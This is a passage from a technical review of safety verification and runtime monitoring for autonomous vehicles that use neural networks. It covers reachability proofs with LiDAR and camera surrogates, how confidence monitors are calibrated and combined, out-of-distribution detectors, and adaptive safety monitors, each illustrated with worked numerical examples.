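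To test the model, they simulated four of the 2019 controllers and compared the results with the real runs. The version of the model that they later used for verification predicted 92% safe runs for one controller, and the real figure was 90%. For the most dangerous of the four, it predicted 29%, but that controller had crashed every time. The team had no separate test set because they had used all of the data for training.

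They then added a "denoiser", a network trained to turn a faulty scan back into an ideal one, and verified that the car could take the right turn from a 20 cm starting range despite the modelled reflections. The proof required 8,236 slices, which took about three hours each on average, or roughly 24,500 hours if run one after another. Verifying the same controller with an ideal LiDAR took about 90 hours in 2019, although the computer and the exact property were different. The new proof covers a more realistic hallway, but whether it corresponds to fewer crashes is unknown because the team left tests of the denoiser on the real car to future work.

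### Closed-loop verification in 2025 and 2026

A more recent paper, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025), uses statistical bounds on a network's errors instead of modelling individual rays. The network estimates the racing car's state from LiDAR, and a conventional controller steers the car. The researchers collect the network's errors from sample runs and use them to calculate a bound for the reachability analysis. With 99 recorded errors, for example, a new error has at least a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest, provided it arises under the same conditions. Because LiDAR fails more often in some positions than in others, they calculate separate bounds for different regions, which makes the reachable sets smaller. The resulting guarantee holds only at a chosen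 level of confidence, so at 95%, up to one run in twenty could leave the computed set.

Cameras are harder to include, because no formula gives the image a camera will produce at a given position. Researchers therefore train a surrogate, a network that generates the image from the car's state, and verify the system with the surrogate in place of the camera. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, did this for a braking car, using 96-by-96-pixel greyscale images. They considered only two seconds of driving and a narrow range of starting distances and speeds. After 800 seconds of computation, about 56% of that range was still undecided. The surrogate and the controller together caused most of the over-approximation, and the car's equations caused much less.

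Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (September 2026) report the most complete result with a camera in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*. They studied a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle up to 60 metres away, starting at any speed up to 30 m/s. They divided the combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells and followed the car for 11.9 seconds. With greyscale images of 32 by 32 pixels, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a collision in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. The work took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor.

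A collision does not necessarily mean that the network made a mistake, because the car sometimes has too little room to stop whatever the network does. The modelled car can slow by at most about 7.9 metres per second every second, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. By the same calculation, it has too little room in almost a third of all the combinations, which probably account for most of the 3,464 unsafe cells.

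In 2020, falsification was the main option for a braking system with a camera, so a complete division into safe and unsafe cells is a considerable advance. But it is still far from covering the car in the modular assurance case, whose images have nearly 600 times as many pixels. The greyscale surrogate's images also resemble a driving simulator's frames poorly, scoring 0.449 for structural similarity, where 1 means identical. Akinwande and colleagues built a better surrogate for colour images, which scored 0.823, but they have so far resolved only about 82% of the cells with it. No formal guarantee connects either surrogate to a real camera.

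One way to get a verified network onto a physical robot is to verify only part of the system. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) use a large model to interpret images and instructions, and a small network with two layers of 32 neurons to choose the final action. For an indoor robot, this small network also receives 11 LiDAR readings. They identify combinations of inputs for which it never chooses a prohibited action, such as driving towards a nearby obstacle, whatever the large model outputs. For other inputs, a separate program checks each action and replaces any that is unsafe. The researchers transferred the system from simulation to a real robot without retraining it.

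This approach needs no model of how the hallway produces the LiDAR readings, because it analyzes the readings directly. But it covers only the network's responses, not the closed loop, so it does not establish where the robot will go over several seconds. It also does not check whether the readings are accurate. If a reflective wall looks like open space to the LiDAR, the robot can hit the wall even when the network responds correctly to the readings.

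## What can confidence estimates and out-of-distribution detectors add during operation?

The racing car could not detect when its LiDAR no longer met the assumptions of its safety proof. *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021), a position paper with Lee as last author, proposes to address such problems by listing the assumptions behind a proof, estimating during operation how likely each one is to hold, and combining the estimates into one number.

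They describe this number as a lower bound on the probability of safety. If the proof is correct, the vehicle is safe whenever all the assumptions hold, and it may also be safe at other times, because a failed assumption does not always lead to an accident. Suppose the assumptions hold with probability 0.7 and the vehicle stays safe in a fifth of the remaining cases. The probability of safety is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, which is above 0.7. This reasoning requires a complete list of assumptions and the true probability that they hold. If a monitor wrongly estimated that probability as 0.8, the estimate would be higher than the actual probability of safety.

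### Six assumptions about an underwater vehicle

The example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline on the ocean floor, a test problem from DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme. One network detects obstacles in images from a forward sonar. Another uses a side sonar to estimate the vehicle's distance and heading relative to the pipeline, and a third steers. The team verified a model of the vehicle with Verisig. The network that tracks the pipeline was too complex to include, so they assumed its estimates were accurate to within a fixed bound.

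Ruchkin and colleagues list six assumptions and explain when each one matters:

| Assumption | Matters if the detector reports no obstacle | Matters if it reports one |
|---|---|---|
| A1: The vehicle is in a state from which verification succeeded | Yes | Yes |
| A2: It moves as the model predicts | Yes | Yes |
| A3: The reported distance to the obstacle is accurate enough | No | Yes |
| A4: The reported distance and heading to the pipeline are accurate enough | Yes | Yes |
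| A5: The detector has not missed an obstacle | Yes | No |
| A6: The detector has not reported an obstacle that isn't there | No | Yes |

If D means that the detector reports an obstacle, the condition for relying on the proof is

(not D and A1, A2, A4, A5) or (D and A1, A2, A3, A4, A6)

The formula printed in the position paper swaps A5 and A6, which contradicts the paper's own explanation and is probably a slip. When a detector reports nothing, it cannot be reporting a false obstacle, so A6 is automatically true. A real monitor using the printed formula would therefore not check for missed obstacles just when they are the danger. Even the corrected formula seems to work only with one obstacle at a time, since a detector that reports one obstacle could still miss another.

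Nobody can check most of these assumptions directly. Checking A3, for example, requires comparing the reported distance with the true distance, which is not available to the vehicle. The assumptions about one component also tend to fail together. Murky water could make the detector miss one obstacle and report the wrong distance to the next, so Ruchkin and colleagues recommend monitoring such assumptions jointly.

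### Combining two monitors

The position paper left open how to combine the estimates. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for doing so. Engineers verify the system under explicit assumptions, build and calibrate a confidence monitor for each assumption, and combine the monitors' outputs with a formula that matches the logic of the assumptions.

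A monitor is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens. When it outputs 0.8, the assumption should hold about 80% of the time. If M is the monitor's output and A the event that the assumption holds, there are two main ways to measure the error:

- **Expected calibration error** is the average size of the gap between M and the actual probability of A given M.
- **Conservative calibration error** is the largest value of p − Pr(A | M = p) over all outputs p. It counts only overconfidence.

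If the assumption holds only 65% of the time when the monitor outputs 0.8, that output has a conservative error of 0.15. If the assumption instead held 95% of the time, the output would be too low, which would increase the expected error but not the conservative error. A third measure, maximum calibration error, is the largest gap in either direction between the monitor's output and how often the assumption holds.

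Raw monitor outputs are often badly calibrated. Ruchkin and colleagues correct them with Platt scaling, which fits a two-parameter curve to past outputs and outcomes. If safety requires two assumptions to hold, the simplest way to combine their corrected outputs is to multiply them, so 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72.

The error bounds for this product rule require the two assumptions to be independent of each other once the combined confidence is known. The combined confidence must also add no information about either assumption beyond what that assumption's own monitor provides. The paper suggests that independence is a cautious simplification unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. But when both assumptions must hold, failing together makes the product more cautious. If each holds 90% of the time, the product is 0.81, which is too low if they always fail together (both hold 90% of the time)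 and slightly too high if they never do (both hold 80% of the time).

If the monitors have maximum calibration errors e₁ and e₂, the expected error of the product is at most the larger of 4e₁e₂ and

s₁s₂ + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the monitors' outputs. (This bound also requires that knowing the product does not make either output more variable.) With errors of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.2, the bound is about 0.14.

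The bound on overconfidence is looser. If the product of the two outputs is x, each output is at least x, because neither can exceed 1. Each assumption therefore holds with probability at least x minus its monitor's error, and both hold with probability at least (x − e₁)(x − e₂). For a product of 0.72 and errors of 0.05, this is 0.67 × 0.67, or about 0.45, so the combined monitor could be overconfident by as much as 0.27. With the same errors, the gap is largest at a product of 0.55, where it is 0.30.

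Most of that gap has little to do with calibration. Even with two perfectly calibrated monitors, the bound allows overconfidence of 0.25 because it uses only the product of their outputs. If the assumptions were independent given both outputs, and each monitor's error stayed within 0.05 regardless of the other's output, outputs of 0.9 and 0.8 would guarantee a probability of at least 0.85 × 0.75, or about 0.64, that both assumptions hold. The published bounds also cover only two monitors, and extending them to the six assumptions in the position paper would require new mathematics.

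The last step extends the bounds from the assumptions to safety. The bound on overconfidence stays the same because the proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold. The bound on expected error grows by two terms that bound how often the vehicle is safe even though its behaviour falls outside the model or violates the assumptions. If this happens often, low confidence is a poor predictor of danger.

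### Two simulated studies

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on Mountain Car and on a simulated underwater vehicle. In each study, one monitor estimated whether the system was in a state covered by the proof, and the other estimated whether recent measurements fitted the model. Mountain Car had noisy measurements and sometimes a steeper hill than the proof allowed for. The underwater vehicle had to turn sharply and stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipeline, and in about a third of its runs a fin could stick and limit the turn. The vehicle study had no obstacles, so it did not test A3, A5 or A6.

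The main measure was AUC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen safe case higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Predicting safety | Mountain Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 2,002 | 194 |
| AUC, better single monitor | 0.699 | 0.796 |
| AUC, product | 0.784 | 0.821 |
| Expected calibration error, better single monitor | 0.241 | 0.111 |
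| Expected calibration error, product | 0.129 | 0.107 |
| Conservative calibration error, better single monitor | 0.436 | 0.316 |
| Conservative calibration error, product | 0.180 | 0.184 |

Combining the monitors clearly helped with Mountain Car. For the underwater vehicle, the AUC rose by only 0.025 and the expected error hardly changed, although the product was less overconfident. The assumptions were relevant to safety. When they failed, the car succeeded only 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time.

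A conservative error of 0.18 is a problem for a safety monitor, so the team tried to reduce it by penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration. For the underwater vehicle, the conservative error fell to −0.08, so the product no longer overstated safety in any range of outputs, but the expected error almost tripled to 0.31.

This approach failed for Mountain Car, where the conservative error fell only from 0.180 to 0.176 while the expected error rose from 0.129 to 0.223. The monitor that checked the model had become more conservative on average, but less conservative when its confidence was above 90%, where overconfidence matters most. Squaring the product didn't help either, because the square of a number close to 1 is still close to 1. Logistic regression, which learns from examples how to combine the monitors' outputs, was more conservative, but it needs data from both monitors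 running together. Ruchkin and colleagues conclude that future work might treat confidence as "an early warning rather than a final arbiter of safety".

*Conservative Safety Monitors of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2023), a later paper from the group, describes a monitor that uses a simplified probabilistic model. The chance of safety is calculated for each state of the model, and during operation the monitor combines these values with an estimate of the current state. Its safety estimates are provably conservative if the simplified model is conservative and the state estimator is well calibrated. The case study involved water tanks, and the paper left finding conservative models of perception to future work.

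### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors only check whether an input resembles the network's training data, so they don't need a proof to start from, as confidence composition does. *iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector with a guaranteed limit on false alarms.

They train a network to recognise how someone has transformed an image, for example by rotating it. The network usually does this well for familiar kinds of image and badly for unfamiliar ones, so its error can serve as a score for strangeness. A single transformation might give a misleading result, so iDECODe adds up the errors from several random ones. It then compares the total with the scores of a calibration set, familiar images that the team kept out of training:

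p = (number of calibration images with at least as high a score + 1) / (number of calibration images + 1)

Suppose two of 99 calibration images score at least as high as the new image. Then p = 3/100 = 0.03, and a detector with a threshold of 0.05 raises an alarm. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The chance that p is below 0.05 is therefore 4%, which is within the chosen limit.

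The guarantee does not cover missed detections, and their rate varies widely. In one experiment, the familiar images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. At a false-alarm rate of 10% on familiar images, iDECODe detected about 94% of pictures of house numbers but only 49% of photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different categories. A simple detector based on a classifier's confidence detected 56% of the house numbers and 51% of the CIFAR-100 photographs. On sound recordings, iDECODe had the best average AUC of the methods compared, but it was only about 0.60, not far above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

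Some dangerous inputs look normal one at a time. If a camera freezes, each image is still an ordinary picture of a road, and only the repetition is unusual. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to such cases by scoring short sequences, 16 frames long in most of the driving experiments. Its network has to recognise changes to the order or speed of the frames, such as playing them backwards, shuffling them or doubling their speed.

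CODiT calculates a p-value for each of several random transformations and combines them with Fisher's method. For two p-values with product t, the combined value is t(1 − ln t). Two p-values of 0.08 are each too high to trigger an alarm at a threshold of 0.05, but their combined value is 0.0064 × 6.05, or about 0.039, which is low enough. In simulated driving, CODiT reached an AUC of 0.997 for fog and 0.989 for night. For snow it reached 0.967, slightly below an older detector's 0.975. It also outperformed the best existing detector on frozen cameras and skidding cars.

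Fisher's method requires independent p-values, and the proof of CODiT's guarantee assumes they are independent. This is doubtful, because they all come from the same sequence. A familiar but slightly unusual sequence could score badly under every transformation, and the combined value would then exaggerate the evidence that it is out of distribution. In tests on the skidding data, however, the average false-alarm rate matched the threshold. The formal guarantee also covers only one sequence at a time. Extending it to a long drive would require a fresh calibration set for every sequence, which is too slow in practice, so CODiT reuses the same sets.

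### Which claim could a detector support?

Neither detector paper presents its method as part of an assurance case, so the method's role in one has to be inferred, but the general connection between out-of-distribution detection and safety assurance is established. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that safety claims apply only within a defined operating domain, and that a system needs some way to detect when it has left that domain.

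Leaving the domain is different from receiving an unfamiliar input, as Lee and coauthors show with the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car designed for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples. The network may also fail to learn a sign for which it had enough examples. An out-of-distribution detector that compares inputs with the training data could reasonably raise an alarm for the Chinese sign and the rare European one, but it has little reason to for a sign that was well represented in the training data.

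In the modular braking case of 2020, a detector could therefore support a claim that the car detects when its camera images no longer resemble the ones used to test the network. It could not support the undeveloped claim that the network makes no errors on the remaining images, because networks also misclassify familiar ones. The conformal guarantee does not support even the first claim, because it only limits false alarms, which shows that the car will seldom brake unnecessarily. The evidence that the car detects dangerous changes is the measured detection rate, which applies only to the kinds of change tested.

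A second problem is that an out-of-distribution alarm does not necessarily mean the system is in danger. The composition paper gives the example of an unfamiliar image of a stop sign, and it is unclear how far such an image invalidates a proof that the car will not collide with anything. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), with Lee as last author, support this concern experimentally in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*. They trained a network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of the resulting movements were very unlike those in training, yet the pole stayed up.

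### Estimating safety directly

One option is to use an out-of-distribution detector as an input to a broader estimate. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, did this for an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera and a neural network to steer along a runway. Their "assurance measure" is the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. A probabilistic model calculates it from the current image, the network's earlier estimates and the aircraft's probable earlier position. If the detector flags the image, the model stops treating it as good evidence of the aircraft's position.

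The measure corresponds directly to a claim in the aircraft's assurance case, and Asaadi and colleagues intend it as part of a "dynamic" case that changes over the system's life. The aircraft can use the number immediately to continue, slow down or stop, while people revise the written argument between missions. In a flight simulator with an overcast sky, they tested a network that had been trained in clear weather. The network's own estimates flagged only 1% of the positions outside the 2-metre limit. The assurance measure flagged 99% of them, but also 20% of the positions inside the limit. Unlike confidence composition, this approach does not need a proof, but it needs data that link images to the aircraft's true position, and its accuracy is limited by that of the probabilistic model.

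In *Monitor and Recover*, Lin and Lee (2025) criticise systems that detect unfamiliar inputs and then refuse to act. People can learn to ignore a system that raises needless alarms, as happens with medical monitors, and doing nothing is a poor option for a vehicle with no human to take over. Lin and Lee would rather monitor safety directly and transform unfamiliar inputs so that the network can use them. So far they have tested the transformation on image classifiers, where it recovered part of the lost accuracy.

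The 2025 safety monitor applies the first idea to the simulated racing car, using a controller from the 2019 study. It predicts the car's next five positions and calculates from them how far the car will stay outside a 0.3-metre margin around the walls. It raises an alarm if that distance is smaller than an allowance for prediction error.

The monitor adjusts the allowance as the car drives, aiming for 10% of prediction errors to exceed it. After each error that exceeds the allowance, the monitor lowers its current error setting by 0.0045, which tends to widen the allowance. After each error that does not, it raises the setting by 0.0005. These adjustments balance when one error in ten exceeds the allowance, so over a long enough drive that share approaches 10% however much conditions change. This is an average over time, so the errors that exceed the allowance could still cluster at sharp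 corners. The guarantee is also weaker over short periods. Over 200 steps, it ensures only that the allowance is large enough about 80% of the time on average.

Lin and colleagues tested the monitor with five LiDAR rays missing, a fault like the one that caused crashes in the real hallway:

| Monitor | Share of violations detected | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction with no allowance | 48% | 100% |
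| With the adaptive allowance | 56% | 92% |
| With the allowance and a retrained predictor | 94% | 76% |

The mathematical guarantee comes from the allowance, but most of the improvement came from retraining the predictor on examples of the same fault, which a car encountering the fault for the first time would not have. The monitor also receives the car's exact position and a perfect map of the walls. Lin and colleagues assume this to separate safety monitoring from estimating the car's state, but the two problems are connected on a real car, because a LiDAR error that makes a wall look like open space could also give the monitor the wrong position for the car.
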